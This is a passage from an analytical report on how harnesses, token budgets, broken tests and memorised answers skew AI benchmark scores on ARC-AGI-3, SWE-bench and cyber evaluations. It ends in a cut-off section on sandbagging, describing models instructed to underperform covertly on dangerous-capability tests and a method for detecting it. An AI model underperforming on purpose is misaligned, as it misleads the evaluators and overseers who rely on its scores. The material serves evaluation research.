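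ARC Prize changed the scoring rule soon after launch. The Decoder's launch article, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, describes a baseline set by the second-best tester and puts Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. The April version of the paper uses a more lenient baseline, the upper median, and puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Every model scored below 1%, so the order meant little. The new rule can't explain every change, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the baseline was easier.

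### Why ARC Prize chose a minimal harness

ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model handles something new, without help from developers who had prepared it for these games. Developers could train a model or design a harness using the public games or many similar ones. ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short system prompt and no tools. In the prompt, ARC Prize tells the model that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the model can leave notes for itself.

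An early experiment supported this decision. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games, and that neither how the grid was presented nor the interface format was limiting the models' performance.

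The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 97.1% shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid in one game when it had the right strategy. A harness can supply both a strategy and a better memory, and a better memory would help in any long task. There is also some evidence that presentation matters. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the first level of a public game as a matrix of numbers and used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With an image of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. Banwait ran this comparison only once, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

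### OpenAI's diagnosis

The first explanations for the low scores focused on the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to investigate GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. It published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

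OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages before they reply. In its own products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, those messages stay in the conversation, so the model can refer back to them. ARC Prize's harness deleted them after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again before every action.

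The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so the harness could drop everything from the earlier levels and the start of the sixth before the model finished it.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Both are general features of its Responses API, the interface through which outside software uses its models. Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output. It spent less time reasoning before each action because it no longer had to start over.

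Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 25 points, even though the public set has only 25 games. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 12 points. OpenAI reports the gain only for both settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Its explanation is plausible, since a model that repeats its exploration uses extra actions, and the scoring rule squares that loss.

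News coverage overstated the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the public set with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private set with ARC Prize's harness. The two sets also differ in difficulty. Under ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This fits the paper's description of the public set as easier, though ARC Prize's testing policy, as it stood in November, describes it as harder.

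### ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the July experiment itself, on public games, and benefited from the result. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private set with two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table lists the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and adds the difference between the two harnesses.

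| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

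With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness, where it had the maximum reasoning effort. Changing the harness therefore raised the score more than any available increase in reasoning effort did.

The Provider Adapter cost less at every setting, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Each of the twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the limit for a single run in ARC Prize's testing policy, so ARC Prize seems to have made an exception for Astra.

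Reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but only about 3 on the Provider Adapter, where scores were so close to 100% that extra effort had little room to raise them. On harder games, effort might matter under both harnesses. The 99.9% is the best of six nearly equal scores, which average 98.3%. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, and with 55 games the differences between these six could easily be due to chance.

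On the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Chance could explain part of this. Another possible explanation, based on OpenAI's diagnosis, is that Astra works through the problem in its visible reply when private reasoning is off, and the harness carries that reply forward. At low effort, it may do this work in private reasoning, which the harness deletes. ARC Prize could test this by comparing the length and content of the notes at the two settings.

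A leak of the semi-private games could explain scores near 100%, but it wouldn't easily explain the difference between the harnesses, because the same model played the same games in both. The comparison with humans depends on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Comparing Astra with Sol

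OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% in a table next to Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's Responses API harness, with two settings changed to match real use better, but many readers saw only the numbers. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, says that the 99.9% versus 7.8% comparison spread widely and that TNW itself had repeated it without the caveat.

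The semi-private results make the problem clear.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The widely repeated comparison is between Sol on the Standard harness (7.8%) and Astra on the Provider Adapter (99.9%), which differ in both model and harness. Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points come from replacing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from then changing Astra's harness. TNW therefore gives 62.7% against 7.8%, both on the Standard harness, as the like-for-like comparison.

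Even this split depends on the order of the two changes. If Sol's harness changed first, the harness would contribute Sol's missing Provider Adapter score minus 7.8, and the model would contribute 99.9 minus that missing score. The harness change would raise both models' scores by the same amount only if Sol scored 45.0% on the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI's public-set experiment allows a rough guess at Sol's missing score. If the new settings raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, the result would be about 22%, or about 33% if they raised it by the same number of points. Astra's lead on the Provider Adapter would then be 67 to 77 points, which is larger than its lead on the Standard harness but well below 92. This guess assumes that the settings help about as much on the semi-private games as on the public ones, which nobody has shown for Sol.

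The missing score doesn't seem to have appeared since. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explained in September that results could come from either harness. ARC Prize had promised in its Astra post to report both from then on, but by late November its testing policy said only that it "may report" results under the two conditions, each clearly labelled. Neither statement commits ARC Prize to retesting older models.

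Banwait's comparison table from November lists GPT-5.5 at 99.99% with "Provider Adapters" on the public set, but Banwait probably attached Astra's score to the wrong model. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's official test, and TNW gives 99.99% as the figure in OpenAI's live announcement of Astra.

Some of the gain on the Standard harness may also come from training on similar games rather than from better general reasoning. Astra came out six months after the benchmark's format became public, and a developer can train a model on such games without seeing the test items. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 was statistically level with Anthropic's older Fable 5 and improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. This pattern is consistent with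 training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 but doesn't prove it.

### Common or provider-specific settings

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

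OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that retain reasoning and use compaction, since these settings match what its customers use in ChatGPT and Codex. It also says that it had previously traced surprisingly low scores on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the reasoning messages.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told critics in July that harnesses built for the benchmark were still off limits, but general settings available to every customer were acceptable. According to The Decoder, he saw "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but could accept the differences if developers clearly reported their settings and costs. OpenAI's two settings meet his conditions because they contain nothing about the games.

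A common harness may still not affect all models equally, which would be a model-by-method interaction. If one developer trains its model to keep its plans in private messages and another trains its model to write them in the reply, deleting the private messages hurts the first model more. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If it did, part of Opus 5's 30.2% to 7.8% lead over Sol came from the interface.

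The Standard harness also rewards note-taking. Astra wrote dense notes in a shorthand it invented, recording the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the next steps of its plan. ARC Prize considered these notes more precise than those of other models. Some of Astra's lead over Sol on this harness may therefore come from better choices about what to write down. This skill is less useful to a user whose software retains the model's reasoning automatically.

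OpenAI's recommendation also has a weakness, because deployed settings change. In July, OpenAI advised evaluators to use compaction. When it launched Astra in September, it said that each compaction can lose details. It also introduced an experimental Codex feature that keeps notes and makes earlier parts of the conversation searchable, and planned to make this feature the default within weeks. A score that matched real use in July might not match it by the end of the year, and an evaluator who follows each developer's latest advice will have trouble comparing results over time.

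OpenAI has an interest in which settings are used, since its preferred ones give its models higher scores. But ARC Prize chose to run Astra under both conditions and published both sets of scores. Its tests, which used a different model and games that OpenAI didn't select, support OpenAI's main claim about the effect of memory. ARC Prize accepts and discloses donations from AI laboratories, and its policy gives donors no control over its methods or when it publishes.

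The Provider Adapter result is the better evidence of whether Astra can solve unfamiliar games of this kind. The Standard result would understate that ability by at least 36 points at every reasoning effort. Choosing a harness is harder when ranking models from several companies, because the Standard harness may favour some models and the Provider Adapter gives each company different help. Publishing both scores for every model would at least show when the ranking depends on the harness.

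### Claims from other harness makers

Companies that build harnesses have reported even larger gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its open-source software raised Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. The harness writes each board to a log file, and Opus 5 can search the log and run its own programs to analyse the game before choosing its next moves.

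The two scores almost certainly come from different games, so they differ in task set as well as harness. Strands Agents mentions that Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", and the public set has 25 games. Opus 5 got its 30.16% on the semi-private set, and *Schema* (2026), which presents another system for playing these games, confirms that only the organisers can run tests on that set.

ARC Prize never reports public-set scores on its official leaderboard, because harness designers can study the public games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human solutions. Strands Agents describes its harness as the one developers use in production, but the code it published builds on PRO-LONG, a system ARC Prize lists among its early testing partners for ARC-AGI-3. Some of the harness's design may suit these games better than it suits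 customers' work.

The gain is probably still large. When Opus 5 came out in July, models had solved only 6 of the 25 public games in official tests, and Strands Agents claims that its harness completed every level of all 25. A run by ARC Prize on the semi-private games would show how much of the gain carries over to them.

Banwait's results are a reason for caution. His agent, which runs an open-weight model, averaged 59.4% on the public games in a single pass and scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The two numbers aren't fully comparable because he calculated the public figure without the extra weight for later levels. The hidden score was still more than 13 times the 1.21 scored by the competition's first milestone winner.

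## Coding and cyber agents under different harnesses and token budgets

On ARC-AGI-3, the harness affected scores mainly by changing what the model could remember. A coding agent's harness can affect scores in more ways, because it also runs the model's commands, controls how much of the output the model sees, and handles the model's mistakes. Much of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from SWE-bench and its successors, in which models try to fix real bugs in open-source software.

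### From an issue to a scored patch

Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from a GitHub issue (a public bug report or feature request) in one of 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets only the text of the issue and the old code, and solves the task only if its patch (the change it makes to the code) passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others already pass and should continue to. In 2024, OpenAI selected 500 of these tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

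One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that Django's login function queries the database even when there is no username. A human fixed this with two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into six functions: context, action, observation, state, control and verification. The table shows where each would affect a typical attempt at the task.

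| Step | What happens | What the harness controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator restores Django's code to its state before the fix | Nothing |
| 2 | The model receives the issue | Context: the instructions and tool descriptions around it |
| 3 | The model asks to search the code for the login function | Action: which commands it may run, and for how long |
| 4 | The search results come back | Observation: how much the model sees, and in what form |
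| 5 | The model edits the function | Action: the format an edit must have, and the response to a malformed one |
| 6 | The conversation grows | State: which earlier messages to keep, shorten or drop |
| 7 | The model tests its own fix | Verification: whether to remind the model to do this |
| 8 | The model says it has finished | Control: whether to stop, continue or retry |
| 9 | The benchmark's program runs the hidden tests | Nothing |

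The model could correctly identify the two lines to add and still fail at step 5 because the harness rejects the format of its edit.

### Large gaps between harnesses

In a widely cited example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench from the data company Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks, and the paper *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the gap between the two scores in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* to argue that the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models on long tasks.

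Both numbers come from the *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* page by Morph, a company that makes a search tool for coding agents. The 45.9% is originally from Scale AI's own leaderboard, which runs every model in the same harness. The 55.4% has a weaker source, since a chart that Quesma (2026) published in April marks it as self-reported. Different parties therefore ran the two tests, and they may have used different settings as well as different harnesses.

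A third result suggests that Claude Code explains only part of the gap. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports 51.4% for Opus 4.5 with Terminus-2, a harness that offers a command line and no special tools. If the three runs are comparable, Claude Code beat Terminus-2 by 4 points, and the other 5.5 points of the 9.5-point gap are between Terminus-2 and the other standard harness. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain a difference of 4 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 9.5.

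Zhang and colleagues also point out that the six leading models on Scale AI's leaderboard differed by only 4.9 points, about half the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. This comparison favours their argument, because the top models on any leaderboard tend to have similar scores, and a wider choice of models would increase the spread. When the benchmark came out, the best models scored about 23% in the same type of harness, according to Scale Labs.

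The other two often-cited figures are for SWE-bench Verified. They come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, which reports that changing only the harness makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. The text gives no scores for the individual harnesses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* and Zhang and colleagues both repeat the figures as percentage points. That is the more natural reading, since the scores are percentages, but if they are relative differences, 11% of a score of 70% would be less than 8 points. Either way, both figures are the largest gaps among the harnesses compared.

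Part of a harness's effect on scores can come from the interface it uses to reach the model. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that using its Responses API raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. The same API's memory settings also raised OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between two interfaces on tau-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays the user.

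Less similar harnesses can produce even larger gaps. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with a generalist harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. SWE-Agent became known for raising SWE-bench scores through a better interface for reading and editing code, so these 34-point gaps are a poor estimate of the difference between two good coding harnesses.

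### Small gaps in scores, large gaps in cost

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They gave two models the same 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses, with nearly identical instructions and a limit of 15 minutes per task. They also calculated tokens per solved task by dividing the tokens used in all attempts, including failures, by the number of tasks solved.

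| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The share of tasks solved differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and most of these differences were not statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that the effect is small, because a test with 50 tasks could easily miss an effect as large as the 9.5 points reported for Opus 4.5. For example, the 95% interval for the 2-point gap between Goose and OpenCode with Qwen runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's.

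The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent. Its breakdown of failures lists 17 solved tasks (34%) for Goose with MiniMax and 22 (44%) for OpenCode, which would make the largest gap 10 percentage points.

The difference in token use looks much more secure, but some of it may come from how the harnesses count. OpenCode reports about 40 times as many tokens as Goose. Goose's total for Qwen works out at about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. A model normally rereads its instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far at every turn, and Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight harness that loads a list of the project's files at the start. All of that seems unlikely to fit into 750 tokens. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it uses each harness's reported total, but they also list differences in token accounting among its possible causes.

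The harness also mattered little on long research tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as making a program run faster, with 2 to 12 hours for each. An automatic checker scored each result from 0 to 1. In the main comparison, all the models used Claude Code. Moving GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code to their developers' own harnesses made their results steadier from run to run, but didn't materially change their best scores in three runs or the ranking of the models.

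Taking the best of three runs can hide a harness effect, because a harness that ruins one run in three will usually still leave a good one. It also narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest models, from 0.237 on average scores to 0.122 on best scores. The unchanged order is also a fairly weak result, since only two of the seven models changed harness.

### When rankings reverse

Rankings reverse when the interaction between model and harness is large enough. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Finding the Right Fit*, which tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows two of the models' results on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

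| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands, which could be chance, so this is poor evidence that it is the better model in that harness. It trails by 19 tasks in PI, which is very unlikely to be chance. The lead changes by 38 points between the two harnesses, about three standard errors if the four results are independent. This is good evidence that the harness affects these models differently, although this is the most extreme of the possible comparisons.

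Li, Zhou and colleagues read matched runs to find out why. The models could usually correct an error once they saw it, but some harnesses didn't show it to them. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks ended in a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra avoids this by setting its own time limits on most of its commands. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. It stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit without the required text. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had completed its design but before it had written any code, while the same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

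A large harness effect may therefore come from one or two default settings. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points, but part of that advantage may come from a reminder of the remaining time, which Li, Zhou and colleagues added before each turn on two of the benchmarks. openJiuwen is a framework, not a finished coding tool, so they had to assemble the agent themselves. They left the other harnesses close to their defaults, apart from setting higher context and output limits for OpenHands.

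Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, propose a way to separate such breakdowns from a lack of skill. They count a run as a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something to score, whether or not the answer is right. The score earned through valid completions is then:

score = share of runs that end validly × average score of those runs

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks on which its run ends validly. It scores 76% in a harness where 95% of runs end validly and 60% in one where 75% do. The 16-point gap comes from the difference in valid runs, not from the model's ability to write code, just as some models score low because a marking program couldn't read their answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested four models in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, including 45 SWE-bench tasks. The ranking of the harnesses varied with both the model and the benchmark,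 and the harness with the best task scores did not always have the most valid completions.

Rankings change less across harnesses when models' scores are far apart. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in six of the seven harnesses and led the much smaller Gemma 4 by 11 to 19 points, depending on the harness. Rankings in the middle of the table varied more. Kimi K3 tied for third in OpenCode but came ninth in Claude Code.

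For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). The amount of variation also depends on the scoring rule. These scores give credit for each finished part of a task, and Sol's varied by 6.6 points, while the share of tasks it fully completed varied by 9.1 points.

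### Whether a developer's own harness is best

A developer can train its model to use its own harness, but that harness doesn't always give the model its highest score. In tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never scored highest with OpenAI's Codex, which trailed the best harness by 2 to 5 points.

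*Harness-Bench* found a similar result for text-based work. Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven harnesses for each of the three GPT-5.6 models on the general tasks. On 26 tasks with images and other media, it ranked first for two of the models and second for the third. In contrast, CAIS reports that GPT models scored 4% to 25% higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. These findings are compatible if Codex is better than a bare command line such as Terminus-2 but no better than other full coding harnesses.

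Comparing a developer's harness with the best of several rivals is also slightly unfair to the developer. Even if all five harnesses suited Astra equally well, the highest-scoring of the four rivals would tend to beat the developer's by chance, by up to about 6 points on 63 tasks. The expected lead would be smaller than that because all the harnesses run the same tasks, so some of the chance variation affects their scores in the same way. Codex's 4.8-point deficit on Terminal-Bench 4 could therefore be due to chance.

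Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and testing that choice on the rest. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this changed average scores by less than 0.2 points but raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points. On these tasks, most of the apparent advantages of matching harnesses to particular models were too small or unreliable to matter much, unless a nearly finished task is no use to the user.

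Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and a leading product such as Claude Code to measure what the best systems can do. It warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities can't assume the developer's product is the best choice, so they have reason to try more than one harness.

### Token budgets in cyber tests

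Harnesses use tokens at different rates, so the token budget affects any comparison between them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) acknowledges that an equal budget may have disadvantaged those two harnesses if they need more tokens than METR's own. A budget that is too small can also make a capable agent fail.

Until late 2025, the token limit seemed to matter little, because most models stopped making progress long before reaching it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular then tested recent models with much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

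Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success at budget B = success at budget B₀ + k × log₂(B/B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so k, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would report 17.5%. Another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, if the trend continued that far. If a risk threshold were set at 20%, the model would be below it when tested with 10 million tokens and above it with 50 million.

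In AISI's tests, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first as successes begin to appear, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too low for estimating what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay more.

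Longer simulations gave similar results. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the 32-step attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains with larger budgets.

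Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a small fixed budget understates the newer models' capabilities the most and makes progress look slower than it is. The effect of the budget also depends on the harness, because a model can use 50 million tokens only if the harness manages a conversation far too long to read at once. AISI used compaction to do this, and can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness.

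How much extra tokens help also depends on the type of task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* covers a later AISI study in which every model's score levelled off within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and hardly at all where feedback was missing or late. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks.

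Even so, AISI sets a low cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons, because without it the models succeed at too many of the available tasks for a horizon to be calculated. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness understate what the models can do. The results are useful for comparing models with one another, but not for estimating their full ability. In July 2026, AISI warned that estimates of cyber risk should always be read together with the budget used to produce them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

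### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A better harness or a larger token budget can't correct a faulty test. Some hidden tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI wanted to avoid both underestimating and overestimating models in its risk assessments. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

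In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of the tasks still had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | In the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function by a name that a correct solution need not use |
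| Tests check for extra functions | 18.8% | In the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs but the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The real share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since tasks with such tests tend to look solved.

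OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 recalled the fix for the Django login task described above when given part of the issue's title. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases and then reviewed them by hand. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models had seen in training or how much this raised each score.

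The two problems make each other worse. A test that requires an unstated function name is almost impossible for a model that has only the issue, but easy for one that remembers the original fix. Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no fault. If the first solves none of the 82 faulty tasks, it scores 75%. If the second remembers the answers to half of them, it scores 83%, although its coding ability is the same. OpenAI found a real case of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points that the best published score had gained in the previous six months.

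OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still uses 484 of the Verified tasks but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, following an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

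This audit also looked for lenient tests, which raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. They were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the first review and 9.4% according to the engineers. If a model can't fairly pass the tasks that are broken in other ways, the highest legitimate score is about 75% to 77%. Yet the best published score had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Either some of these tasks are less broken than the reviewers thought, or models are passing them through lucky guesses, memory or copying.

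The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models found the solutions in the projects' stored history of changes. Evaluators can prevent this by removing the later history from the model's copy of the project, but they can't remove what the model learned in training.

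An outside audit of the full benchmark gives some support to OpenAI's estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because the issue is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. The upper end is close to OpenAI's figures when tasks with lenient tests are excluded.

Other researchers can't easily use OpenAI's findings to correct existing scores. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the results of both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone and see how much of the 9.5-point gap between Opus 4.5's two harnesses remained.

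## Models built to underperform and the methods that recover their ability

A model that sandbags performs worse than it could, so its score understates its ability even when the tasks are fair, the harness works and the scorer parses every answer. An auditor can find a faulty benchmark task by reading it, but can't detect sandbagging that way.

Repeating a biased test only makes the wrong score look more certain. Suppose a model answers 80% of chemistry questions correctly in ordinary use but only 40% when the questions look like part of a dangerous-capability test. A second evaluator who runs the same test will also get about 40%. Because the error depends on the test, evaluators have to change the test conditions to find it.

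*Propensities Please* (2026) instructs a model to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests. The model answers data-analysis questions both with and without a note warning that high scorers will have some of their abilities removed. If accuracy is lower with the note, the model was deliberately underperforming. The comparison fails if the model also underperforms without the note. *Propensities Please* acknowledges that sandbagging is hard to detect for this reason, because evaluators have to measure it against an ability they may not know.

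### Who causes the underperformance

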